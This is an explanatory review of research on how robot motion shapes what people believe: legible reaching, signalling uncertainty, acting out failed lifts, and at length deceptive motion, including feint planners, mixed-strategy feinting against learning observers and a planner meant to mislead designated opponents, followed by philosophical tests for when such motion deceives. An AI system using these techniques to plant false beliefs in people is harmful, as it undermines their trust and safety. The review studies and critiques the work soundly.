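For each person, the less competent robot planned 48 failures and 16 successes. According to the first two rows, people left about 5.4 failures and 15.7 successes uncorrected. Failures would then make up 26 per cent of the uncorrected trials, but the third row gives 4.1 per cent. For the more competent robot, the same calculation gives 1 per cent instead of 7.1. Swapping the first and third rows makes the figures fit closely, so the paper probably mislabels these two measures. If so, people overlooked a larger share of failures with the more competent robot, as the researchers had predicted,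 rather than the smaller share that the paper reports.

A robot that takes silence as approval will learn each overlooked failure as a success. Wang and colleagues consider this worse than an unnecessary correction, which at least shows the robot the right hole. They advise designers to be more cautious about silence when the robot is highly competent. But whichever way the rows are labelled, the arithmetic suggests more caution with a less competent robot, which fails so much more often that its uncorrected trials are more likely to be failures.

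The timing of a correction may also reveal what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing this task. They attribute the data to the 2025 study, although that paper reports only 60 participants. One program learned when people tend to intervene for a given path and goal. If someone grabs the arm just as it turns away from the red hole, red becomes a more probable goal. Another program used the point where the person took hold of the gripper and the direction they first moved it to predict where they would release it.

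Adding timing to position and direction gave a better early estimate of the goal when the correction came within the first 90 per cent of the path. Including later corrections made the estimate worse with timing than without it. Timing also added nothing once the person had released the gripper, because they usually released it very close to the goal. Timing could therefore help a robot assist sooner during a correction, but the researchers have tested this only on recorded data.

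They also checked which features of the robot's motion help predict when people step in. They found that efficiency and direction of travel mattered at several stages, but they do not report that removing the legibility score made a difference.

### Showing how sure the robot is

In *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, Hough and Schlangen (2017) point out that research on legible motion usually assumes the robot is certain of its goal. Their robot picks up objects in response to speech and may mishear "green" as "grey", so they had it express doubt by waiting longer for confirmation or moving more slowly. Observers could infer how well the robot had understood a request, and with the more expressive of two strategies, they could also tell how uncertain it was.

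A robot could use its path to show which object it has in mind and its timing to show how sure it is. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) tested timing alone by having an arm carry a cup along the same path at different speeds, with and without a pause. Forty people rated the robot as less confident when it paused and more confident when it moved faster.

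To explain this, Zhou and colleagues assume that people think a robot sees better when it moves slowly or stops. Under this assumption, only an unsure robot has a reason to slow down. Their model's predictions correlated at .86 with people's average ratings of eight timings. The researchers had fitted the model to those same ratings, but when they fitted it to random numbers, the correlation averaged only .3.

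Pausing also made the robot seem less competent and its motion less natural. A robot that pauses to show that its guess is uncertain may lead people to underestimate what it can do.

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, warn of the opposite error, in which a robot that always moves in the same way seems more certain than it is. They designed four motions for an arm approaching an object and showed animations of them to 55 people:

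| Intended state | Main features of the motion | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach with one pause | 47 |
| Curious | Looks at the object from different sides as it approaches | 29 |
| Hesitant | Slow approach with five pauses and three retreats | 34 |
| Fearful | Abrupt retreat and shivering | 38 |

People saw all four motions together, so they could have matched some of them by elimination. Thirteen people mistook the curious motion for hesitant, and 14 mistook the hesitant one for fearful. These confusions matter because a robot that is looking for more information needs different help from one that can't decide. The researchers also set the motions by hand and have not yet connected them to a robot's actual uncertainty, so people can't yet use a shiver, for example, to infer what the robot believes.

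### Acting out a failed attempt

In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) have a robot that cannot lift a heavy cup act out an attempt. The robot keeps its hand on the cup while raising its elbow, which shows both what it was trying to do and why it failed. If it just stopped with its hand on the cup, a person might think that it had crashed or was waiting for permission.

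Their planner searches for the arm movement ξ that minimises:

c(ξ) + (1/λ) × [sum of squared changes in the arm's position from one step to the next]

The second term keeps the movement smooth, and λ sets its weight. The hand must stay where it got stuck, and the arm must not hit anything. The cost c is low when the elbow, shoulder and base move as the hand would have moved if the task had succeeded. If v is the movement of one of these parts and w is the movement the hand could not make, that part contributes:

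−|v| × |w| × (cos θ)^k

Here θ is the angle between the two movements. A high k favours moving in the right direction over moving far. Suppose the hand should have gone straight up, and the elbow can either rise 10 cm vertically or move 20 cm at 45 degrees. If we leave out |w|, which is the same for both, the vertical movement scores 10. The diagonal one scores 14 if k is 1, but only 7 if k is 3, the value the researchers used in their studies with people. With k at 3, the planner chooses the smaller, clearer movement.

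Kwon and colleagues also tried two cost functions that were more obvious choices. With one, the robot copied the change in joint angles from a successful lift, but this lowered its elbow. With the other, it copied where its elbow and shoulder would go in a successful push, but this made it swing to the side.

In two preliminary studies, each with 60 people, the attempt was clearest when the robot moved quickly, returned at a moderate speed and did this three times. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or pushing a shelf. Half saw the acted attempt, and the others saw the robot back away and return to the point of failure, also three times and at the same speeds.

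With the acted attempt, 95 per cent of people picked the correct goal, compared with 60 per cent for the repeated failure. The improvement was largest for pushing, since a hand resting against a shelf could mean many things. People also understood the cause better. When they ranked five possible causes, the average rank of the true one improved from 3.02 to 1.98. The method cannot show whether the cup is too heavy or the robot too weak. It also covers only tasks in which the hand gets stuck, so it could not show, for example, that the robot had failed to see the cup.

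The attempt is staged, because the robot already knows that it cannot lift the cup and that raising its elbow does not help. What it conveys is still true, since the robot did have the goal of lifting the cup and cannot achieve it. But the apparent effort could mislead people. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the fast movement may work because the robot appears to spend more energy on it. Someone who thinks the robot is straining might wait for it to succeed. Kwon and colleagues asked participants about the robot's goal, the cause of its failure and their opinions of it, so the study doesn't show whether anyone drew that conclusion.

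After comparing the two robots, people rated the one that acted out an attempt as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to help it and work with it again. Both robots had failed at the same task, so the higher ratings did not reflect greater ability. A robot that makes its limits clear may deserve more trust, but the motion does not prove that the limits are real, because the planner uses whatever point of failure it is given and would produce the same convincing attempt for a cup the robot could easily lift.

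## A robot that feints

A planner that can predict what people will conclude from a movement can also choose a movement that misleads them. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) adapted the method behind legible motion to plan deceptive motion, which keeps the observer from inferring the robot's actual goal. They mentioned military uses but were more interested in games and sport, where a good opponent must be able to feint. They ran seven studies, ranging from one in which six people drew feints for a dot on a screen to one in which 12 people tried to snatch a bottle before a robot arm could take it.

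### Reversing the legibility score

A legible path keeps the probability of the true goal, G*, as high as possible. A deceptive path keeps it as low as possible:

minimise ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) dt

The observer model and search method are the same as for legible motion. Unlike the legibility score, which gives early moments the most weight, this formula gives them no extra weight.

In the example with bottles at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), four paths to the right-hand one compare as follows, with path length as the cost:

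| Path | Waypoint | Probability of the true goal there | Length, relative to the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | (1.5, 2) | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Straight | (0.5, 2) | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Up the middle, then across | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Feint to the left | (−1.5, 2) | 0.24 | 1.38 |

At (−1.5, 2), the hand is where it would be on a legible reach for the left-hand bottle. The observer model assigns that bottle a probability of 0.76, which leaves 0.24 for the true goal. The feint is about 38 per cent longer than the straight path because the hand goes to the wrong side and has to come back.

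Dragan and colleagues describe three strategies, each with its own formula:

- The exaggerated strategy picks a decoy goal, which the robot is not pursuing but moves as if it were, and maximises the probability of that goal. With only two goals, this is the same as minimising the probability of the true one.
- The switching strategy makes first one goal more probable and then the other. In their version, the path suggests the decoy goal for a quarter of the time, then the true goal, then the decoy goal again and finally the true goal.
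- The ambiguous strategy minimises the difference between the probabilities of the two goals, so the observer learns as little as possible until the robot has to commit itself.

The model predicts that an exaggerated path will work best, because it can make people confident of the wrong answer, while an ambiguous path can only leave them undecided.

### How people design feints

Dragan and colleagues drew the three strategies from a study in which they asked six novices and a senior animation designer to sketch deceptive paths for a dot in a series of simple scenes. The novices exaggerated towards a decoy goal in 67 per cent of cases. Most of these paths passed over the top of the decoy, often circling it first as if the dot were hovering. The novices switched between goals in 14 per cent of cases and kept the goal ambiguous in about 5 per cent. In another 7 per cent, they sent the dot to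 the decoy without exaggerating and then on to its true goal.

These percentages come from only six people, who often changed strategy between scenes to try something new. But the animator also preferred a decoy. In the animator's main design, the dot lined up with the wrong goal, moved towards it and turned away only when it had almost arrived.

Some participants also planned the dot's speed. Most of them thought it should dart to its goal at the end, before an observer could react. Others wanted it to move slowly throughout, because people who are lost tend to walk slowly, so a slow dot would seem lost.

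In another study, six people reached for real objects while a motion-capture system recorded their arms. Three exaggerated their movement towards the wrong object and changed direction just before reaching it, much as the planner's paths do. One moved to the wrong object without exaggerating, and pointed out that in a game, an exaggerated movement would make an opponent suspicious.

The observer model infers which bottle the robot is after, but doesn't account for the possibility that the robot is trying to mislead anyone.

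### Testing the feints on observers

To test the feints, Dragan and colleagues showed 234 people online the beginning of a dot's movement and asked them to guess its goal. The dot followed the planner's exaggerated path, the animator's path, a novice's hovering path or a straight line, and the video stopped at one of three points. The feints misled significantly more people than the straight line at every point except near the end of the planner's path, where 65 per cent guessed correctly. The planner keeps its paths smooth, so the dot has to start turning earlier than on the animator's path. The novice's hovering path misled people for longest.

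The researchers conclude that the planner performed on par with the animator, but their equivalence test fell just short of significance (p = .07), so a small difference remains possible.

Another 313 people saw part of an exaggerated, switching or ambiguous path. Exaggeration misled the most people and switching the fewest, and all the differences were significant. The ambiguous path worked better than the model had predicted. Many people were unsure of the goal, as intended, but a surprising number were confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one side, even though it was moving straight up the middle.

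The method also worked for a robot arm with seven joints. Among 120 people who saw the arm reach for one of two bottles, the feint was significantly more misleading than the direct reach. Some people reasoned from efficiency, as Csibra and Gergely would expect. One wrote that the first movement to the left "seemed like an inefficient motion" for a robot reaching for the other bottle. When the arm turned towards its true goal, some took this for an adjustment before it grasped the bottle on the left. A few guessed correctly from the start, but only because they were mistaken about how the arm could swing.

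Like the planner for legible motion, this one can miss a better path that takes a very different route, such as around the other side of an obstacle. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, divided the scene into a grid and used linear programming, which finds the best solution overall. In a scene with obstacles and two goals, their feint produced wrong guesses twice as often as one from the 2015 method, and ten times as often as the shortest path. They recruited 320 people to compare four planners, but their reported test statistics would fit 240 people and three planners.

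In a second scene, with four goals and 240 people, the two methods did not differ significantly in how often people's first guess was wrong. Savas and colleagues also asked for a second guess, and people were wrong both times more often with the newer method.

Feints depend on people expecting the robot to be efficient. If they expect it to wander, they infer little from a detour to the left, and the planner by Savas and colleagues takes the shortest path. If the observer in the bottle example is only a tenth as strict about efficiency, the probability of the true goal at (−1.5, 2) rises from 0.24 to 0.47, so a path 38 per cent longer would hardly mislead anyone.

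### Stealing a bottle from the robot

In the sixth study, 12 people played against a robot arm. They had to guess which of two bottles it would take and grab that bottle first, and they scored more the faster they did it. The arm reached directly in two practice rounds, once for each bottle, and then feinted in the round that counted.

Seven people thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Three thought the arm had to move that way, for instance because it needed to stretch. The other two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. So a feint can succeed even when the person watching doesn't recognize it as a feint.

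People rated the robot on 7-point scales before and after the feint. They rated it more adversarial (p < .001) and less trustworthy (p < .01) afterward. The rise in engagement (p = .032) was no longer significant after a correction for testing several ratings at once. The intelligence rating rose by 0.75 points, which was not significant even before the correction (p = .11). Dragan and colleagues nevertheless list intelligence in their discussion among the ratings that deception significantly increases.

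The study had no comparison group for which the robot reached directly in the final round, so some of the change, especially the robot's higher rating as an adversary, could come from playing a real round after two easy ones. The drop in trust is easier to attribute to the feint, because several people explained it that way. They accepted that the robot had played by the rules, but now knew that it could trick them. One person who thought the feint was deliberate trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rule.

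In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) did compare a deceptive handover with a direct one. Their robot arm held out an imitation ice cream cone on a 55-centimetre rod and, like a Turkish ice cream vendor, repeatedly pulled it away before handing it over. They analysed ratings from 90 people, who each experienced both this routine and the direct handover, in random order. Nobody had told the participants to expect tricks.

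People enjoyed the teasing more than the direct handover and found it more engaging. They rated the teasing robot slightly more competent, but less reliable, ethical, transparent, benevolent and safe. Ratings did not differ significantly between short and long versions of the routine, and people who managed to take the cone felt no safer than those who did not.

This pattern resembles the one in the bottle game, and this study had a larger sample and a better design. But the robot spent much of the routine dodging the person's hand, which can annoy people without misleading them about where the cone is going. A rod moving quickly near someone's hand may also feel unsafe, whether or not the motion is deceptive. The ratings therefore reflect the whole routine, not only the feints.

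Players may welcome deception when it is an obvious part of the game. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, de Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues describe a game in which people defend four towers from a mobile robot that tries to knock one over. In a study with 78 people, most of those who played against a deceptive robot saw deception as one of its abilities, and the deception added to the fun they reported.

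### Feinting more than once

A robot that always feints soon stops fooling people. Suppose a person thinks that the robot feints with probability q and that either bottle is equally likely to be the goal. After the robot clearly swings to the left, the probability that its goal is the right-hand bottle is q. As q approaches 1, the swing reveals the goal as reliably as a movement without a feint would, because the person can simply infer the opposite bottle.

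Dragan and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. The person earns 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one:

| | Robot signals its true goal | Robot feints |
|---|---|---|
| Person believes the motion | Person +1, robot −1 | Person −1, robot +1 |
| Person assumes the opposite | Person −1, robot +1 | Person +1, robot −1 |

If the robot feints with probability q, a person who believes the motion earns 1 − 2q per round on average, and a person who assumes the opposite earns 2q − 1. Against a robot that feints 80 per cent of the time, someone who always assumes the opposite earns 0.6 per round. Both choices earn zero only when q is one half, so against a clever opponent the robot does best by feinting at random half the time. By the same reasoning, the person should believe the motion half the time.

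In the last of the seven studies, 51 people each watched a dot move in six rounds. The video paused halfway through each movement so that they could guess where the dot was going, then showed the rest. One group saw an exaggerated feint every time, and another saw only ambiguous paths. The third saw a feint in the first round and then a mixture of feints and legible motion.

In the first round, everyone who saw a feint guessed wrong, compared with about 40 per cent of those who saw an ambiguous path. By the sixth round, the constant feints had become much less effective and misled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous paths did (p < .01). Over all six rounds, the mixture produced significantly more wrong guesses than either other strategy.

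The game does not predict that advantage, since feinting half the time should make people wrong half the time. One likely reason is that the third group saw feints in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and legible motion in rounds 3 and 5, so someone who believed every movement would have been wrong in four rounds out of six. People seem to have kept believing the motion, since they made more mistakes in the rounds with feints. The legible rounds may have maintained their trust, but the study cannot separate this from the effect of showing them twice as many feints as legible movements.

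Dragan and colleagues expect the mixture and the ambiguous strategy to become equally effective over many rounds. The ambiguous strategy would then have the advantage because its paths are shorter. In the bottle example, the path up the middle is about 3 per cent longer than the straight path, while alternating between the feint and the legible path makes the motion 24 per cent longer on average.

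*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2019) extended the test to 20 rounds with a simulated mobile robot and 60 people. The robot chose between the three kinds of feint and a direct path, and sometimes added a last-moment turn to the other target. It chose at random for half the participants, while for the rest it became less likely to repeat a strategy it had just used.

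People moved a slider between the two targets as they watched. The error was the slider's average distance from the true target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 in every round when the robot avoided repeating itself. It began at a similar level when the robot chose at random, but fell in later rounds. An error of 0.5 may mean only that people were unsure, because leaving the slider in the middle also gives 0.5.

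Ayub and colleagues included the direct path because they expected people who had seen several feints to misread it. If people do, a robot that often feints also loses the ability to inform them by moving honestly. Only seven of the 12 people in the bottle game thought the robot's movements were intentional, whereas all the participants who saw the less repetitive robot did. They rated it 6.8 out of 7 for intelligence and 2.2 for trust, but nobody rated an honest version for comparison.

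Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, ran 400 simulated rounds against a neural network that learned the robot's true goal after each round and adjusted its predictions. Feints that followed a fixed pattern became less effective. A planner that changed its path after each round also could not keep up with the network, which had always learned something new by the time the next round began.

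The planner by Cao and colleagues is designed to predict what the network will learn. Throughout the 400 rounds, it kept the probability of the true goal lower than the other methods did, though its paths were slightly longer. In a further test, a simulated pirate used the network's predictions to chase the robot. The pirate caught the robot more often as the network learned, whichever planner the robot used, but the increase was slowest with the new planner. No people took part in these tests, and the six-round study suggests that people can learn to recognize a repeated feint much faster than the network did.

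### Misleading people by accident

People can draw the wrong conclusion from motion that nobody designed to deceive them. In the tea-order study by Dragan and colleagues, one participant felt tricked by the randomly generated functional motion. Another said this motion made her less confident even when she already knew which cup the robot would take.

If a random search sent the hand through (−1.5, 2), the observer would see the same movement as in a planned feint and be just as likely to guess wrong. Dragan and colleagues therefore suggest that a robot could use their model to measure how deceptive its motion is and avoid misleading people by accident. For example, it might calculate the probability of the true goal along each path before moving, and reject any path on which another goal became more probable. This would rule out the accidental feint but allow the straight reach, on which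 the true goal's probability never falls below 0.5.

None of the seven studies tests such a check, which could only be as accurate as the observer model. A path could pass the check and still mislead people whose expectations differ from the model's predictions, as some people's did for HERB.

### Clear to one observer and misleading to another

An operator may want some observers to recognise a robot's goal and others to miss it. A patrol robot's route, for instance, might need to be clear to the guards but not to an intruder. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes DUBIOUS, a planner for such situations.

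The programmer gives each observer a motive, M, from −1 for a determined opponent to 1 for a full partner, and marks the part of the scene that the observer can see. The legibility score for each observer covers only the visible part of the path. The best path is the one that maximises:

[sum of M × Legibility over partners] + [sum of |M| × (1 − Legibility) over opponents]

A partner with a motive of 1 therefore counts four times as much as an opponent with a motive of −0.25. To deal with opponents, the programmer can have the robot either move towards a decoy goal while an opponent is watching or stay out of the opponent's view as much as possible.

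At each step, DUBIOUS tries 100 random variations of the current path and uses their scores to improve it. It does this instead of following a gradient because its score does not change smoothly. As with the original legibility score, the paths become more extreme with more steps. Yammanuru and colleagues stop after 1,000.

These are the legibility scores in three scenes with one partner and one opponent, where a good path scores high for the partner and low for the opponent:

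| Scene | Path | Partner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their views partly overlap (motives 1 and −1) | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoiding the opponent's view | 0.540 | 0 |
| The opponent sees everything the partner sees (1 and −0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| The partner sees everything the opponent sees (0.25 and −1) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
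| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

DUBIOUS does well in the first scene because the two observers see different parts of the path. The robot can move clearly towards its goal where only the partner is watching, then pass quickly through the opponent's view or avoid it. In the other two scenes, one observer's view lies entirely inside the other's, so almost any movement that misleads the opponent also misleads the partner, and both scores fall together.

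In the second scene, the straight path is better even by the formula that defines the problem, scoring 0.431 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.442), or 0.57, against 0.54 for the path from DUBIOUS. This can happen because DUBIOUS does not maximise that formula directly. For opponents, it rewards a high probability for the decoy goal, which isn't quite the same as a low probability for the true one.

The score of 0 for avoiding the opponent's view is also misleading. Yammanuru and colleagues assume that an observer who sees nothing gives every goal a probability of zero, but a real opponent could still guess. With three equally likely goals, the true one would keep a probability of 0.33, higher than the decoy path's 0.294. The decoy might then be the better strategy, even though it scores worse in the table.

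Yammanuru and colleagues did not test DUBIOUS on people. The observers were all simulated, and their beliefs came from the same formula that the planner uses, so nobody knows whether one person would recognise the goal while another misread it. The planner must also be given where each observer is looking and whether they are a partner or an opponent. It also assumes that observers stay still and do not share what they have seen. In practice, an opponent might learn the robot's goal by watching how the partner responds.

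## When shaping belief informs and when it misleads

Choosing a motion for its effect on belief is not enough to make it deceptive. The helpful swing to the right and the feint to the left come from almost the same program, and both aim to change what the observer believes. The hallway robot, the yielding car and the robot that acts out a failed lift also move as they do partly because of what people will conclude. Careful handwriting is likewise meant to affect what a reader concludes, and it is not deceptive.

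A robot that ignores observers still shapes what they believe. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) points out that people keep interpreting what a robot does, whether or not anyone designed it to communicate. *Communicative Robot Signals* (2023) likewise separates the signals a designer intends from the meanings people find in purely functional motion. Whether a robot informs or misleads must therefore depend on more than whether it shapes belief, perhaps on whether the belief is true, how the motion produces it, or whom it benefits.

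### What counts as deceiving

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates what deception is from whether it is wrong. This distinction is useful for robots because a feint in a game can deceive without doing harm.

The philosopher James Mahon defines deceiving as always intentional. The deceived person must acquire or keep a false belief, partly through their own agency, and the deceiver must know or truly believe that it is false. A feint fits this definition closely, because the person reasons from the movement to the wrong bottle. If a randomly planned reach happens to suggest the wrong cup, it isn't deception under this definition, because nobody intended it to.

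The ambiguous path up the middle is harder to classify. If it works as planned, people stay undecided, so it keeps them from a true belief without giving them a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unresolved dispute over whether deception must aim at false beliefs or may also aim to block true ones. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* distinguishes deceiving from withholding information, and the ambiguous path mostly withholds. The path also does not strictly fit Dragan and colleagues' definition of deceptive motion, which is tricking the observer into believing that the robot is not heading for its actual goal.

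Mahon's requirement of intention is hard to apply to robots. Danaher notes in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) that people accuse robots of being deceptive about, among other things, whether they have intentions. He therefore starts from an account by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who argue that every conversation has standing norms, such as telling the truth or staying on topic. On their account, a speaker deceives by breaking those norms for an ulterior end. The statement may be true, as when someone distracts a listener with an irrelevant fact, which Isaac and Bridewell call paltering.

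Danaher extends this from speech to appearance and behaviour. On his definition, a robot deceives when:

- it uses a signal
- in a way that violates the expectations people usually attach to that signal, most often by being false or misleading
- and this serves an ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party such as its manufacturer.

Mahon's definition of deception can be too narrow for motion, and Danaher's too broad. If a planner has no intentions and its designer's intentions do not count, Mahon's definition excludes even the feint. Read literally, Danaher's could include the helpful swing, which violates the expectation of an efficient reach and serves an end other than picking up the bottle. He probably would not accept that reading, because the swing is meant to tell the person something true that they want to know. But then his definition requires more than a broken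 expectation, and depends also on what the person ends up believing and whose interests that belief serves.

### Whether people have to recognise the signal

Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, made a different distinction in his 1957 paper *Meaning*. He argued that a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend to produce a belief in the listener, and intend the listener's recognition of that intention to help produce it. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. He wants to produce a belief but does not want the detective to recognise this, so by Grice's standard he has not told the detective anything.

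Grice later described how people can communicate by openly departing from what a listener expects. If a professor's reference for a philosophy student mentions only excellent English and regular attendance, the reader wonders why it says so little and concludes that the student is poor at philosophy. Knepper, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to robots in *Implicit Communication in a Joint Action*. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025) summarise it in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* as the claim that any deviation from a robot's expected behaviour can convey information about the task.

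Knepper and colleagues express this mathematically as reducing entropy, a measure of how uncertain the observer is:

H = −[sum of P(G) × log P(G) over all goals]

With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two bottles has an entropy of 1, and a 90 to 10 split has an entropy of 0.47. The entropy is the same whether a feint has left the observer 90 per cent sure of the wrong bottle or a legible reach has left them 90 per cent sure of the right one, so entropy alone cannot show whether the motion misled or informed them.

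In some tasks, the robot and the person have not yet decided what to do, so the robot's motion cannot misrepresent their decision. Yang and Mavrogiannis had 24 people work with a wheeled robot to carry a stick past an obstacle, without agreeing on a side beforehand. The robot estimated how uncertain its partner was about the side and chose velocities that reduced this uncertainty while still making progress. The pairs completed the task more successfully than with controllers that had no such mechanism, and people found the robot more fluent and competent. When the robot nudges the stick to the left, the person may come to believe they will pass on the left, and this becomes true partly because the person acts on that belief. The robot is influencing a joint decision as well as showing its own part in it. According to a talk abstract on Robohub, a robot navigating a hallway can also deliberately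 influence the outcome to improve it for the group.

*Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) defines signalling as intentionally changing one's behaviour to convey information to someone else. A volleyball player might exaggerate a pass to the right so that a teammate can read it. In the paper's model, the player weighs the disadvantage of departing from the ordinary movement against how much the exaggeration improves the teammate's chance of recognising the pass. The same calculation can produce a feint against an opponent, so it doesn't determine whether a signal is honest.

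Pezzulo and colleagues also do not require the other person to notice that the movement is a signal, but they point out that an observer could tell by comparing it with two models, one of ordinary reaches and one of exaggerated ones. People seem able to do something like this. Trujillo (2019) argues in *Seeing the unexpected* that observers attribute a further intention to someone whose movement is more exaggerated than its purpose explains. In *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, people without a shared code sent each other messages through the paths of moving objects, and a model based on surprise reproduced the messages accurately.

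### Five tests

Taken together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask about a robot's motion:

- Truth: is what the motion conveys true? This comes from Mahon's requirement of a false belief.
- Calibration: does the observer end up about as confident as the robot? None of these accounts states this test. It extends the test of truth to beliefs that come in degrees.
- Other inferences: does the motion leave people with accurate beliefs about the robot's abilities and commitments? Danaher covers abilities that a robot pretends to have or hides. Including commitments extends his idea, and Belhassein, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, in *Addressing joint action challenges in HRI*, give a reason to do so, since communicative cues also tell a partner what the other will stick to.
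- Openness: would the motion still work if people knew why the robot chose it? This adapts Grice, who asks whether a speaker wants their intention recognised. None of the accounts asks whether a signal would survive being found out.
- Interests: does the motion serve the person watching? Danaher and Isaac and Bridewell both treat the end that a signal serves as decisive for whether it is acceptable.

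The answers for the main cases are partly matters of judgement:

| Motion | Truth | Calibration | Other inferences | Openness | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm swings away from the wrong bottle | True | Good if the robot's goal is settled | People may think the arm has to swing | Still works | Served |
| Hallway robot moves to one side | True unless it changes sides | Depends on how often it changes | People may think it has noticed them | Still works | Served, more so if the side suits the person |
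| Car brakes early to yield | True if it stops | Good if it almost always stops | Accurate for braking, less so for an artificial dip of the nose | Still works | Served |
| Robot acts out a failed lift | True | Good, since the robot has already failed | People may think it is still trying | Probably still works | Served |
| Arm feints towards the wrong bottle | False | Poor | Some people thought the arm had to stretch | Stops working | Not served, except as part of a game |

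Only the feint fails both the truth test and the openness test. The failures are linked because a person who knows the arm is feinting will not form the false belief.

The doubts about the other four motions mostly concern what else people infer from them. In the hallway, the fixed-side robot showed truthfully which side it would take, but it had chosen that side at random. A person who sees it move over might conclude that it has noticed them and would stop if they stumbled into its path. Goyal and colleagues did not ask about this. Programmers can also try to create such impressions deliberately. *Towards robots that seamlessly navigate around people* describes an algorithm that generates motion to make a robot seem competent, broken or curious. If a robot uses it to seem competent when it isn't, people could rely on an ability the robot lacks, even if every movement shows its goal truthfully.

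It matters most that a robot follows through on a signal when someone acts on that signal and cannot easily go back. A hallway robot that adapts to the person may move left and then switch sides. This accommodates a person who is also still deciding, but it would be dangerous in a car whose motion has led a pedestrian to step out.

The tests of calibration and interests also need to cover the robot's behaviour over many encounters, because judging one movement at a time can give the wrong answer. When a robot mixes feints with legible reaches, each legible reach correctly informs the person on that round, but it may also help later feints mislead them. If the robot feints half the time, a person who becomes 90 per cent sure after a legible reach is overconfident, even though they are right that time.

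### When the robot is less sure than it looks

Suppose someone is steering a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot estimates a 60 per cent probability that they want the right-hand bottle. A second person at the table wants whichever bottle is left. The robot exaggerates its motion towards the right-hand bottle, and the second person becomes 90 per cent sure that the arm will take it.

If the robot's 60 per cent estimate is accurate, the arm will end at the right-hand bottle in 60 of 100 such cases, but the second person expects it to do so in 90. Suppose that reaching early for the left-hand bottle saves the person 2 seconds if they are right, but loses them 6 seconds if they collide with the arm and have to start again. Reaching early is then worthwhile only if they are more than 75 per cent confident that the arm will go to the right-hand bottle.

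| Belief in the right-hand bottle | What the person does | Average time saved | Average squared error of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, with no cue | Waits | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60%, matching the robot | Waits | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90%, after exaggeration | Acts early | −1.2 seconds | 0.33 |

At 90 per cent, the person expects to save an average of 1.2 seconds (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6) but actually loses an average of 1.2 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6). The last column gives the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the right-hand bottle as 1 and the left-hand one as 0. By this measure, the exaggeration leaves the person worse informed than seeing nothing would, even though it pointed towards the more likely bottle.

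This is not deception under Mahon's definition, because the robot has no reason to believe that the right-hand bottle is the wrong answer, and in most cases it is the right one. Calibration needs a separate test because the person was equally overconfident in all 100 cases, yet 60 of them pass the test of truth.

Even without exaggeration, a robot can look surer of its goal than it is. With the earlier pair of bottles and half the squared distance as the cost, an observer would give the right-hand bottle a 60 per cent chance when the hand is 0.2 units to the right, and 90 per cent when it is 1.1 units to the right. An ordinary straight reach is already 0.5 units to the right at its halfway point, which is too far for a robot that is only 60 per cent sure. To convey 60 per cent, the robot would have to aim between the bottles. People can easily miss such a faint cue, so timing or a display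 may show the robot's doubt better.

Whether the 90 per cent is a mistake also depends on what the person wants to know. The person holding the joystick knows which bottle they want and needs to know which one the robot has guessed. The robot's best guess is definitely the right-hand bottle, so for them 90 per cent is, if anything, too low. The person across the table wants to know where the arm will end up, and the same movement misleads them. Liu and colleagues tested legible assistance only on the people steering.

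When a robot is certain of its goal, calibration is a reason to exaggerate its motion, because a straight reach leaves the observer less sure of the goal than the robot is.

### Whose interests the motion serves

Isaac and Bridewell think a robot may sometimes deceive for a greater good, much as a person may lie to protect someone. According to Danaher, studies by Malle and Voiklis suggest that people already give consequences more weight when judging robots than when judging other people. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* is more cautious. It considers a robot that deceives a patient with dementia for the patient's own good, and asks whether even that intention justifies giving robots the capacity to deceive. It notes that researchers had no guidelines on the matter.

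Dragan and colleagues mention research in which a machine tricks patients into exerting more force during physical therapy. Because the patients benefit from their false belief, the deception would pass the interests test but fail the truth test, and a single total score for all five tests would hide that disagreement. Patients could settle the matter by agreeing beforehand to a programme that sometimes misstates their effort. They would then know that deception was possible, but not when it was happening.

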